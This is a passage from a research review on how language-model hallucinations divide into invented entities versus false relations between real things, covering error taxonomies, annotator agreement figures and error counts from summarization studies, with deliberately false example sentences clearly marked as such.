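# Invented entities and false relations in generated text: are they distinct failures?

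## What it means to invent an entity or a relation

Language models write by predicting what text is likely to come next, and the result is usually fluent but sometimes false. Researchers call the false parts hallucinations. Entity fabrication is naming a person, work, place, product or other thing that does not exist, such as a court case that no court ever heard. Relation fabrication is falsely linking things that all exist, such as crediting a real novel to a real author who did not write it.

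The difference has some practical importance. A reader who looks up an invented title will find no such book, but the same check won't catch a real title attributed to the wrong real author. Models don't necessarily make the two errors in different ways, though, and much of the published evidence doesn't separate them, because many studies count a real name in the wrong place as an "entity error". Precise definitions therefore have to come first.

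### Facts as triples

A single fact is commonly written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a draft standard from the web standards body W3C, defines triples formally. Asserting a triple means claiming that the relation holds between the subject and the object. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes how research on automatic summarization uses triples to compare a summary with its source. Huang, Feng and colleagues note that "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" give triples that do not match, unless the extraction tool works from a fixed list of relations. Below, r stands for the relation itself, however it is worded.

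The W3C model takes for granted that every name in a triple denotes something. That is reasonable for a database and unsafe for generated text, so existence needs a set of its own. Let E be the set of entities that exist and F the set of true triples. Then a claim (s, r, o) is

- an entity fabrication if s ∉ E or o ∉ E;
- a relation fabrication if s ∈ E and o ∈ E, but (s, r, o) ∉ F.

Every triple (s, r, o) is true, an entity fabrication or a relation fabrication, and never more than one of these. The two failures differ in whether changing the relation can correct them. A triple can be in F, the set of true triples, only if both s and o are in E, the set of existing entities. So if s ∉ E, then (s, r, o) ∉ F whatever r is, and a claim about a non-existent person stays untrue even if the verb changes. In a false claim about two real people, only the relation is wrong, and changing one word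 may correct it.

Logicians have long disagreed about whether a claim about something that doesn't exist can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010), an article on logics that allow empty names (names that refer to nothing), traces the question to Aristotle. He held that if Socrates exists, one of "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" is true, and that if he does not exist, both are false. "Negative" free logic follows him in making every simple claim with an empty name false. "Neutral" free logic gives such claims a third value, neither true nor false. "Positive" free logic lets some of them be true, at least those of the form "a is a". The definitions above require only that the claim is not true, so they work under the negative and neutral conventions but not under the positive one.

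Fiction is a hard case here. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" looks true in some sense, yet Holmes is not in E. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) does not count fictional characters from creative works as invented entities, which seems sensible.

### One true sentence and four false ones

Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1895. Four small changes make that sentence false.

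| Sentence | What changed | Does everything named exist? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie married Théodore Vasquelin in 1895. | An invented husband | No | Entity fabrication |
| Marie Curie married Paul Langevin in 1895. | A real physicist in Pierre's place | Yes | Relation fabrication (substituted entity) |
| Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie in 1895. | The verb | Yes | Relation fabrication (predicate error) |
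| Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1905. | The year | Yes | Relation fabrication (substituted entity) |

Cases like the Langevin sentence cause most of the confusion in the literature. The sentence contains a wrong name, so an annotator will naturally mark an entity error, but Langevin and Marie Curie both existed and only their marriage is made up. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) make similar substitutions in a passage about the US drug regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. They change "approved" to "rejected", the Ebola vaccine to a COVID-19 vaccine, and 2019 to 2014. They label the second change an entity error, though none of the three changes introduces anything invented.

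The Vasquelin sentence needs a caveat as well. Somebody somewhere may bear that name. What does not exist is the man the sentence is about, a husband of Marie Curie. The same holds for a well-known real case from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their systems summarized an article about the British politician Zac Goldsmith and wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". The objection Maynez and colleagues raise is that no Conservative MP has that name, which is the right test. (One could also read "Goldwin" as a garbled "Goldsmith", in which case the summary misspells a real man. The text alone does not decide it.)

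A marriage with a date involves three things, and W3C's triples can express such facts only indirectly, usually by treating the wedding as an entity and attaching the year to it. But the "divorced" sentence then becomes a claim about an event, the Curies' divorce, that never happened. If E included every event that a sentence can describe, each false relation would become an invented entity and the distinction would vanish. E must therefore include only what a text picks out as a thing, such as a person, book, company or named battle, and leave what a sentence merely reports about these things to the relation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw the line in much the same place in *HAD*, where they count a made-up quotation from a real person as a false claim about that person and not as a new entity.

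Years are also unusual in that, like numbers, they are hard to invent. In W3C's scheme a date is a "literal", a value from a range fixed by the data type, so any well-formed year denotes a year. To invent a date, a model would have to write something like 30 February. Countries are nearly as hard to invent, although they are not literals, because they form a short public list and a wrong answer is almost always another country on it.

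Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked small language models about made-up subjects. Some answers used real entities, such as one that placed "Tedoso Hall" in the United States and one that placed a made-up star in the constellation Scorpius. But another answer named the chief executive of the made-up "Dalete Systems" as "Golan Vekstein", whom Lu and colleagues class as a non-existent person. A model has plenty of room to invent an entity when asked for a chief executive and almost none when asked for a country. A test built from dates and countries will therefore find few invented entities, whichever model is tested. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, count people, places, dates and plain numbers as entities, and a rate of "hallucinated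 entities" calculated this way includes many slots where invention was hardly possible.

### When the reference is a document

So far "true" has meant true of the world, but much of the research, and nearly all of the early research, checks text against a document instead. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, treat this as a choice of reference world, which means specifying what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence in a conflict before judging any claim true, false or unknown. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

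The terms for these two standards are faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. Text can meet either standard without meeting the other. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where, according to that document, they took place. The answer "Mars" would be faithful but not factual, and "Paris" would be the reverse. Not all papers use the terms this way. Pagnoni and colleagues use "factuality" throughout, but they judge text against the source article, so they measure faithfulness.

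For a document D, let E_D be the things D mentions and F_D the claims D supports. An entity is now "new" if it lies outside E_D. This is a much weaker charge than non-existence, because many claims about an entity outside E_D can be true, while no claim about an entity outside E can be. Cao and colleagues describe an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name are new, but both were correct.

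One clause can contain an invented entity, a false relation and a correct detail that is not in the source. The full "Goldwin" summary describes a Conservative MP bidding to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The MP does not exist, the link between a Conservative and the Labour candidacy is false, and the year is correct but absent from the article. Giving the summary a single label would lose two of these three findings.

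Maynez and colleagues also introduced the most widely used division of unfaithful content, into intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material the source lacks. In the standard example of an intrinsic error, from Huang and colleagues, the source says "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football" and the generated text says "Jenny likes playing football". Jenny and playing football both appear in the source, so only the relation between them is fabricated.

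An invented entity is nearly always extrinsic, because a news article will rarely mention a person who doesn't exist. But extrinsic errors also include false claims about real entities that the source doesn't mention, and extrinsic material can be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article never mentions China. China is a real entity, and the article gives no grounds for calling the claim wrong.

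The definitions have also drifted. That survey, like Huang and colleagues, defines intrinsic content as contradicting the source and extrinsic content as something the source can neither confirm nor refute. These definitions resemble those of Maynez and colleagues but lead to different classifications in some cases. Maynez and colleagues class "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because all its parts appear in the article, although on their own account the article only fails to confirm the claim. They class the "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith" as extrinsic because the word is new, although the article gives the man's name as Zac. Under the survey's definitions, the first error would probably be extrinsic and the second intrinsic.

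Bang and colleagues changed the definitions further, calling a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they treat the outdated answer as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. Later work has adopted these definitions, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which uses them to sort its test sets. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from 2020 and 2026 may therefore measure largely different things.

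### A made-up name in the question

In the Tedoso Hall example, the experimenters made up the name. Under the definition, "Tedoso Hall is in the United States" is an entity fabrication because its subject does not exist, but the model invented no entity and only attached a real country to the name it was given. In an invented answer, by contrast, the non-existent name first appears in the model's own output.

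In the examples from Lu and colleagues, the answer may be real or invented whether or not the subject exists. Models gave a real country for a made-up hall and an invented chief executive for a made-up company. Asked about the real violinist Yehudi Menuhin, a model gave him a non-existent father, "Salomon Menuhin". Asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a real camera part, a model named Nike, which is a real company but the wrong answer.

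Experiments often use made-up subjects because the replies are easy to score, since the only right one is to decline. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled 62,411 plausible terms and names, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so "non-existent" here means "unattested", which is a reasonable proxy but not proof. Any reply that does not decline counts as a hallucination. Across six widely used small models, the hallucination rate was 33.4% when the question asked what the thing means and 16.2% when it asked whether the thing exists. The benchmark therefore measures, in good part, how readily a model accepts a false presupposition. The bookshop "Storyhouse" in Bang and colleagues is a similar test, as are the question pairs in *Abstention Direction in Large Language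 Models* (2026), which differ only in whether the name is real or fictional. None of these tests measures how often a model produces a non-existent name when asked about something real.

The variable that matters in these experiments may be whether the model knows about the subject, rather than whether the subject exists. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls an entity "unknown" if the model gets every tested attribute wrong, and "known" if it gets at least two right. By this definition, an obscure real film can be as unknown as the made-up "20 Angry Men". Jung and Gonen likewise conclude that their non-existent concepts can serve as a proxy for rare real ones. "Unknown subject" is the better term for all of these, meaning a name in the question about which the model has learned nothing, whether or not it refers to something real. If the subject is real and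 the model gives a real but wrong country for it, the result is a relation fabrication. Evidence from unknown subjects therefore bears on both failures, and a paper that cites it as evidence about invented names needs a further argument.

The definitions can separate entity from relation fabrication, but one can define a line through any set of errors. Whether this line matters depends on what else changes across it:

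- Is an invented name easier to detect than a false link between real ones, for a person with a search engine or for an automatic checker?
- Do models invent names for the same reasons that they link real ones wrongly, or do the two have different causes in the training data and the training process?
- Do the two leave different traces in a model's internal activity while it writes?
- Does a remedy that reduces one also reduce the other, or can it leave the other untouched, or even increase it?

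## How error taxonomies draw the line

Nearly every published figure for "entity errors" or "relation errors" comes from annotators applying a taxonomy, which is a list of error labels with rules for assigning them. The lists differ a good deal, partly because researchers don't agree on what they are classifying. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that hallucination has no consensus definition and that the share of papers giving an explicit one has fallen steadily since 2021. Six taxonomies are most relevant to invented entities and false relations. Four come from summarization and define errors relative to the source text, and the other two define them relative to facts about the world.

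### Labels for the parts of a sentence

Pagnoni and colleagues took the core of their scheme, FRANK, from frame semantics, a linguistic theory in which a predicate (usually a verb) calls up a scene with a set of participants. "Approve" calls up someone who approves and something approved. These participants are the core elements of the scene, while time, place and manner are non-core elements. FRANK has one label for each component:

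- A predicate error gets the scene itself wrong, as when "rejected" replaces "approved".
- An entity error puts a wrong participant in a core role, or gives the right participant a wrong attribute, in a scene that the source does describe.
- A circumstance error gets a time, place or other non-core element wrong.

The entity label also covers reversed roles. "The vaccine approved the regulator" would count as an entity error, although only the order of the names is wrong.

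Four more labels cover problems outside a single scene. A coreference error is a pronoun with the wrong antecedent or none. A discourse link error joins statements wrongly, for instance by placing clinical trials before the DNA sequencing that preceded them. A grammatical error makes a sentence meaningless. An out-of-article error, the most natural label for an invented person, adds information that the source lacks. Pagnoni and colleagues define such information as entities that the article does not mention or relations that cannot be verified from it, so the label covers invented people, real people whom the article does not name, and unsupported claims about people whom it does name.

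Later schemes separated the two questions that FRANK had mixed, namely which part of the sentence is wrong and whether the wrong material comes from the source. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, merged nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact. They sorted errors into a grid, with intrinsic or extrinsic on one axis and noun phrase or predicate on the other. A noun-phrase error lies in words that serve as subject, object or prepositional object, and a predicate error lies in the main verb or in words closely tied to it. (They added two labels for sentences that are wrong from end to end.)

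The taxonomy's example of an extrinsic noun-phrase error is a summary in which a magnitude-7.5 earthquake halts shale gas drilling in Lancashire. No earthquake that strong has struck Lancashire, so the error could be described as an invented earthquake or as a real tremor with the wrong magnitude. It gets the same label in the taxonomy either way.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, combined the two approaches. They took predicate, entity and circumstance errors from FRANK, split each into intrinsic and extrinsic, and kept coreference errors as a seventh type. They then paid people to write single errors into existing summaries, producing 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. The extrinsic entity errors vary in kind. One changed "homegrown players" to "foreign players", where the altered word is an adjective. Another changed a thief's way into a building from an elevator shaft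 to a staircase. A third replaced a woman called Claire Nugent with "Tim Horton", which Ma and colleagues describe as a random name, though it belonged to a well-known Canadian hockey player. The label is the same whether the summary now names a non-existent person or makes a false claim about the hockey player.

Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, use nearly the same grid for summaries of conversations in the DiaSumFact dataset. In one dialogue, Lucas is waiting at an airport while Vanessa, whose flight has fallen through, tries to get another ticket. Three false sentences about this dialogue receive different labels, though none invents a person: "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" is an intrinsic entity error, "Lucas has emailed the airport" (he phoned) is an extrinsic predicate error, and "Lucas is waiting at the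 train station" is an extrinsic circumstance error.

### Labels for claims about the world

A summary has a source to check against, whereas an answer to an open question usually has none. Mishra and colleagues designed their scheme, FAVA, for such answers, and their annotators checked claims on the web. It has six labels, most of which they illustrate with the footballer Lionel Messi:

- **Entity**: one entity is wrong, and changing it alone can make the sentence correct. The example gives Messi's birth date as June 12, 1987, when he was born on June 24.
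- **Relation**: a verb, preposition or adjective is wrong, as in "Lionel Messi acquired PSG", the Paris club that in fact acquired him.
- **Sentence** (or Contradictory): evidence contradicts the whole statement, and no small edit can save it.
- **Invented**: the statement contains an entirely fabricated entity, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick".
- **Subjective**: the statement is an opinion.
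- **Unverifiable**: the statement is factual, but a search turns up nothing for or against it, as with Messi's singing to his family in his free time.

The birth-date example is a relation fabrication in the strict sense, because it replaces one real date with another. It would probably be a circumstance error in FRANK, which treats times as circumstances.

Invented is the only label in the six schemes for which non-existence is the criterion. Mishra and colleagues use it when an annotator can verify that an entity does not exist, and use Unverifiable when the available evidence cannot settle a claim. This distinction is hard to apply, because a search that finds no airplane kick looks much like a search that finds nothing about Messi's singing. Their prompt for language models also defines Invented more loosely than their own definition does, extending it to entities that are "not known"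 and to "misleading information", neither of which implies non-existence.

At least one later scheme draws the same line. Xu and colleagues use the label Fabricated Entity for concepts, names or objects without any real-world basis, and a separate label for made-up claims about real entities. Both come under "fact fabrication", which covers claims that established knowledge cannot directly refute. False claims that it can refute go under "fact contradiction". *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of annotated Arabic answers, similarly separates contradicted facts from fabricated content, but its fabrication label covers invented factual content in general, not only invented things. It labels stretches of text rather than whole answers, since one answer may contain both a wrong entity and a fabricated source.

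*HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) keeps FAVA's entity, relation and sentence errors and drops the rest, so its scheme has no label for an invented thing. GPT-4 inserted the errors into sentences from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. In a typical entity error, the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party becomes the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan, also a real party. The sentence errors are more far-fetched, such as a companion of Muhammad winning a Nobel Prize for Physics, but they too are mostly false claims about things that exist.

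The table translates all these labels into the strict terms. For the summarization schemes it assumes that the source document is true.

| Scheme | Label | In strict terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues | Predicate; Circumstance | Relation fabrication |
| | Entity | Relation fabrication, mostly |
| | Coreference | Relation fabrication if the antecedent is wrong, neither if it is missing |
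| | Discourse link | Neither (the false link joins statements, not entities) |
| | Out-of-article | Either one, or a true claim |
| | Grammatical | Neither |
| AggreFact, Tang and colleagues | Intrinsic noun phrase; Intrinsic predicate | Relation fabrication, nearly always |
| | Extrinsic noun phrase | Either one, or a true claim |
| | Extrinsic predicate | Relation fabrication, or a true claim |
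| | Whole sentence, intrinsic or extrinsic | Either one, or a true claim |
| BUMP, Ma and colleagues; DiaSumFact, Zhu and colleagues | Intrinsic predicate, entity or circumstance | Relation fabrication, nearly always |
| | Extrinsic entity | Either one, or a true claim |
| | Extrinsic predicate or circumstance | Relation fabrication, mostly |
| | Coreference | As in FRANK |
| | Link (DiaSumFact only) | Neither |
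| FAVA, Mishra and colleagues | Entity; Sentence | Relation fabrication, mostly |
| | Relation | Relation fabrication |
| | Invented | Entity fabrication |
| | Subjective | Neither |
| | Unverifiable | Undecided |
| HalluVerse25, Abdaljalil and colleagues | Entity; Sentence | Relation fabrication, mostly |
| | Relation | Relation fabrication |

Comparing scores for "entity" and "relation" errors on these datasets therefore mostly means comparing substituted entities with predicate errors, which are both kinds of relation fabrication. In FAVA, the way to compare invented entities with false relations is to compare Invented with Entity and Relation combined.

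### Three ways to mend one false triple

Even the line between substituted entities and predicate errors is less firm than the labels suggest. Consider the false triple (Marie Curie, married, Paul Langevin). Three different edits make it true:

- Change the subject: Jeanne Desfosses married Paul Langevin.
- Change the relation: Marie Curie had an affair with Paul Langevin.
- Change the object: Marie Curie married Pierre Curie.

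Annotators will see an entity error if they have the first or third edit in mind, and a relation error if they have the second in mind. The false sentence alone doesn't determine which is right.

A false claim about real entities can usually be repaired by changing either an entity or the relation. Let F be the set of true triples. An entity repair for the false claim (s, r, o) exists if (s′, r, o) ∈ F for some other subject s′, or (s, r, o′) ∈ F for some other object o′. A relation repair exists if (s, r′, o) ∈ F for some r′. Two real things nearly always stand in some true relation to each other, so a relation repair is nearly always available, and an entity repair usually is too. FAVA's definition of an Entity error requires only that changing one entity *can* make the sentence correct, so most relation errors also meet it.

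In practice, annotators label an error by whichever repair looks smallest or most natural. Mishra and colleagues built this into their procedure by requiring annotators to enter a proposed correction for each entity or relation error they marked. The two leading schemes, FAVA and FRANK, can therefore give the same sentence different labels. In FAVA, "Lionel Messi acquired PSG" is an example of a relation error, because changing "acquired" to "was acquired by" fixes it. Under FRANK, it would be an entity error, because the two participants are swapped.

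Comparing a sentence with a source document narrows the choice of which part to call wrong, but can still leave more than one option. "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" becomes true if "Lucas" replaces "Vanessa", which is presumably why Zhu and colleagues class it as an entity error. It also becomes true if "has not reached" replaces "is waiting at", which would make it a predicate error.

Where an annotator starts and stops highlighting can matter just as much. Two of the datasets in AggreFact had marked spans of text as intrinsic or extrinsic without saying which part of the sentence was wrong. Tang and colleagues assigned this automatically, calling a span a predicate error if it contained a predicate and a noun-phrase error otherwise. Highlighting "Paul Langevin" therefore gives a noun-phrase error, while highlighting "married Paul Langevin" gives a predicate error. Annotators do vary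 in this way. In *Mycelium*, a study of measurement in hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) examined a different dataset that had kept every annotator's markings of the same model outputs. Of 6,280 pairs of markings that differed, 22.3% differed only in extent, with one person's spans lying inside the other's.

Entity fabrication avoids part of this ambiguity, since changing the verb cannot correct a claim about an invented person such as Théodore Vasquelin. But a scheme that classifies errors by how they are corrected may still fail to record that the name was invented. "Marie Curie married Théodore Vasquelin" meets FAVA's definition of an Entity error, since replacing the name with Pierre Curie corrects it, and it also meets the definition of Invented.

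The demonstrations that Mishra and colleagues gave to language models suggest that a made-up name tends to be labelled Entity, not Invented, when replacing it with a real one would correct the text. In one, a passage sets a novel on "the Purple Planet", which is not a known planet's name, and the label is Entity because changing "Purple" to "Red" corrects it. In their synthetic training data, the 3DO Interactive Multiplayer, a real games console, becomes the non-existent "3DO Interactive Singleplayer", and the label is again Entity. The Invented label goes to things with no obvious real counterpart, such as a Broadway musical called "Stranded Stars". If human annotators did the same, counts of Invented errors understate how many non-existent things the models named.

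### How far annotators agree

Agreement figures show how much these ambiguities matter. Researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For FRANK, three crowd workers judged each of 4,942 summary sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual. For the category of error, kappa was only 0.39, measured on the sentences that all three workers had judged not factual. On average, 73.9% of workers chose the majority category. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, since the figure would be 67% if one worker in three dissented every time.

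Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contains an error and 60.3% on the exact type. They mention Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, but give percentages. If these are raw agreement rates, they are hard to compare with FRANK's figures because they include agreement by chance. If two annotators each marked a quarter of all sentences as wrong, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and 75.1% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.34. If each marked half, the kappa would be about 0.50.

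Careless crowd workers don't fully explain the low agreement figures. Pagnoni and colleagues blame such noise for some of the confusion in their data, but more expert annotators also disagree. After a failed trial with crowd workers, Zhu and colleagues recruited twelve graduate students, nine of them doctoral students in language processing. Across six pairs of these annotators, kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 for whether a sentence had an error and from 0.25 to 0.44 when the type of error was also counted. The pairs then discussed their disagreements and settled all but 0.3% of the sentences, which suggests that people can reach a common answer but need discussion to do it.

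The same gap appears in newer work on other kinds of output. In *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, three annotators checked 100 labelled examples and typically agreed on which spans were hallucinated, but sometimes differed on which of twelve types applied. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a language model's labels with human labels on records of AI agents at work. Agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.595 for errors a reader can check on the spot and at most 0.211 for logical and referential errors. The paper's explanation is that two qualified reviewers "may legitimately disagree" over whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference.

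Agreement is much higher when annotators can see the correct sentence. Abdaljalil and colleagues showed annotators each original sentence beside its altered version and got kappas of 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), the successor to that dataset, used the same side-by-side display and reached an average of 0.83. We would expect this if much of the disagreement comes from the choice of repair, because the original sentence supplies the repair. But these annotators also had fewer labels to choose from, and each altered sentence was meant to contain one deliberately inserted error, so the higher agreement may not come only from seeing the original.

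People have trouble applying the categories even when they can see the correct text and are introducing the error themselves. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to write specific types of error and had to relabel 16% of the results. One annotator, asked for a circumstance error, changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million, which the researchers reclassified as an entity error.

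Annotations also differ between datasets. FRANK and the earlier annotations by Maynez and colleagues cover many of the same machine-written summaries. When Tang and colleagues merged the two, they found 98 summaries labeled consistent with the source in one dataset but not in the other. The mix of error types also looked "dramatically different", especially in the shares of extrinsic noun-phrase and intrinsic predicate errors.

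Some of that difference comes from converting one scheme to another. Tang and colleagues classified all of FRANK's entity errors as extrinsic, but in FRANK's own example of an entity error, the Ebola vaccine is replaced with the COVID-19 vaccine, which appears in the source text. They acknowledge that FRANK was the hardest dataset to convert, and they left it out when they compared error detectors by error type.

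### Are the types natural kinds?

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members share an underlying nature, so that what we learn about some of them applies to the rest. Gold is a natural kind, unlike "things in this drawer". Hallucination researchers often treat error types as if they were natural kinds, for example when they look for the cause of entity errors or a detector suited to them.

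Poor agreement alone does not refute this, because people can also disagree about real categories that are hard to see. But in FRANK, workers often confused predicate and circumstance errors with out-of-article errors, which Pagnoni and colleagues attribute to differing views on whether a relation is verifiable from the article. The workers were therefore disagreeing about a rule rather than the facts of the case. Together with the repair ambiguity, this suggests that "entity error" and "predicate error" describe how an annotator would correct a sentence at least as much as what went wrong when a model wrote it.

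Pagnoni and colleagues reply that the categories improve the most important judgment, whether a sentence is right or wrong. They compared the majority verdict of three workers with an expert's on 201 sentences and obtained a kappa of 0.86. An earlier study had reached only 0.65 with three workers and 0.74 with more than nine. Pagnoni and colleagues credit the typology with making the decision more objective. This explanation is plausible, since someone who checks the verb, then the participants, then the time and place will probably miss less than someone who only asks whether the sentence is right.

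The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Pagnoni and colleagues also trained their workers, made them pass a qualification test, checked them continuously and paid bonuses, and elsewhere in the same paper they credit the annotation interface for the improvement. No group worked under these conditions without the categories. The difference between 0.86 and the 0.58 between individual workers doesn't show a gain either, because a majority vote cancels out individual slips. Even if the typology caused all of the improvement, the result would only show that it is a useful checklist, which it could be even if the borders between its categories were a matter of convention.

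Whether a person or book exists does not depend on how an annotator would rewrite the sentence, so the line between invented entities and other errors could be sharp even where the line between entity and predicate errors is blurred. The published agreement figures offer little evidence on this, because FRANK and its successors never had annotators judge whether anything was invented, and FAVA reports a single figure, 60.3%, for all six of its labels.

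### What current benchmarks can distinguish

Belikova and Rykov describe the current state of these labels across several dozen benchmarks and detectors. They treat a detection score as a property of the detector and benchmark together, because the benchmark's labels and annotation rules determine what counts as a correct answer. They sort benchmarks into three groups by the distinctions their labels make.

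Binary and coarse benchmarks record only whether a text is wrong, or roughly how wrong. Their labels do not separate an invented source from a misattributed real one, so their results cannot show whether the two failures differ. A second group records how a claim relates to the evidence. FActScore breaks a text into small claims and marks each as supported or unsupported. RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, separates conflict with the documents from "baseless" additions. Like the extrinsic label, "unsupported" and "baseless" cover both invented entities and claims about real ones. Only the third group, which includes FRANK and FAVA, describes the form of the error.

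Belikova and Rykov find recurring correspondences between the schemes, though these are many-to-many. They group FAVA's Entity and Relation labels with FRANK's entity, predicate and circumstance errors as "local semantic errors". They group FAVA's Invented and Unverifiable labels with FRANK's out-of-article errors as unsupported additions. This grouping also places substituted entities with wrong verbs rather than with invented things.

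They also ask where a benchmark's errors come from, and they mistakenly list FAVA's benchmark as synthetic, meaning that researchers planted the errors. Mishra and colleagues planted errors in the data they used to train their detector, but the benchmark consists of real answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, which people then annotated. Its Invented errors are therefore things that the models made up without being told to. BUMP and HalluVerse25 are synthetic, and the number of invented names in them depends on the instructions and on what the annotators or GPT-4 came up with.

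## What summarization research found about each kind of error

Most published counts of factual errors by type come from summarization research, because annotators can check a summary against its source document. Most of the early work uses two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) pairs each article with a summary of about three sentences, and systems trained on it can do well by copying. XSum pairs each BBC article with a single sentence written by a BBC journalist, so systems trained on it have to condense and reword much more.

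### Which errors early summarizers made

For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers check 2,250 summaries, 250 from each of nine system-dataset pairs. The workers found at least one error in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DM summaries, even though the CNN/DM summaries are longer and so have more room for errors. These results are now historical, since even the strongest system tested, BART, dates from around 2020.

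In the table below, the "any error" column gives the share of all summaries that were faulty. The columns to its right give the share of those faulty summaries with each type of error. (Grammatical errors and two rare types are left out, and one summary can have several errors.)

| Dataset and system | Any error | Entity | Predicate | Circumstance | Coreference | Out-of-article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
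| CNN/DM: sequence-to-sequence | 74.8% | 46% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| CNN/DM: pointer-generator | 26.5% | 46% | 4% | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| CNN/DM: Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 6% |
| CNN/DM: BERTSum | 27.2% | 37% | 10% | 10% | 23% | 13% |
| CNN/DM: BART | 23.8% | 25% | 4% | 8% | 33% | 17% |
| XSum: pointer-generator | 96.9% | 28% | 16% | 11% | 1% | 34% |
| XSum: TConvS2S | 89.8% | 24% | 10% | 18% | 1% | 45% |
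| XSum: TranS2S | 96.9% | 32% | 10% | 15% | 0% | 44% |
| XSum: BertS2S | 83.7% | 25% | 10% | 23% | 0% | 38% |

In FRANK, entity and coreference errors were the most frequent types on CNN/DM, and out-of-article and entity errors were on XSum. FRANK's entity errors are mostly relation fabrications, so false relations between real things were common on both datasets. Invented entities would mostly be counted as out-of-article errors, but that category also includes many other errors, so FRANK gives only a rough upper limit on how often entities were invented.

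The pointer-generator can either choose each word from its vocabulary or copy it from the article, and on CNN/DM it often copied whole sentences. It made errors in 26.5% of its CNN/DM summaries and 96.9% of its XSum summaries. Multiplying the rates in the table shows that out-of-article errors affected about 1% of all its CNN/DM summaries and about 33% of its XSum summaries, while entity errors rose only from about 12% to 27%. Copying therefore kept out almost all new material but did much less to prevent the system from joining copied pieces wrongly. It may also cause some coreference errors, because a pronoun copied without its context can lose its antecedent, as Zhu and colleagues observed in summaries of meetings.

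Systems trained on XSum also learn to add details, because its human-written summaries often contain details that are not in the article. Cao and colleagues traced some of BART's additions to these summaries. They trained one model to fill in missing names on XSum and another on CNN/DM, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the true additions in BART's XSum summaries. Many were probable only under the model trained on XSum. The names with the largest gap between the two probabilities appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, compared with 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/DM.

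For systems of that period, the mix of errors seems to have depended more on the dataset than on the system's age. In the annotations that Tang and colleagues merged, extrinsic errors made up about half of all errors on CNN/DM, with a slightly lower share in newer systems. On XSum, the share held steady at 70%. The shares for narrower error types are less reliable because annotators of the same systems disagreed about them.

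Dialogue summaries vary in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues found more extrinsic errors in summaries of meetings (QMSum) than in summaries of everyday chats (SAMSum). QMSum's human-written summaries also contain more words that don't appear in the source. On SAMSum, intrinsic errors predominated for every system except a fine-tuned GPT-3, the only large language model in the comparison.

### New to the article, but not always invented

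Some of the details that summaries add are true, like Juncker's title and first name. Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens by extracting 2,838 entities from 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and looking up whatever the article did not support:

- 1,921 entities (67.7%) had support in the article.
- 441 (15.5%) did not, but were correct. One summary correctly added that an event took place in Cardiff.
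- 421 (14.8%) did not, and were false or impossible to confirm. One summary gave a café the name "Waverley".
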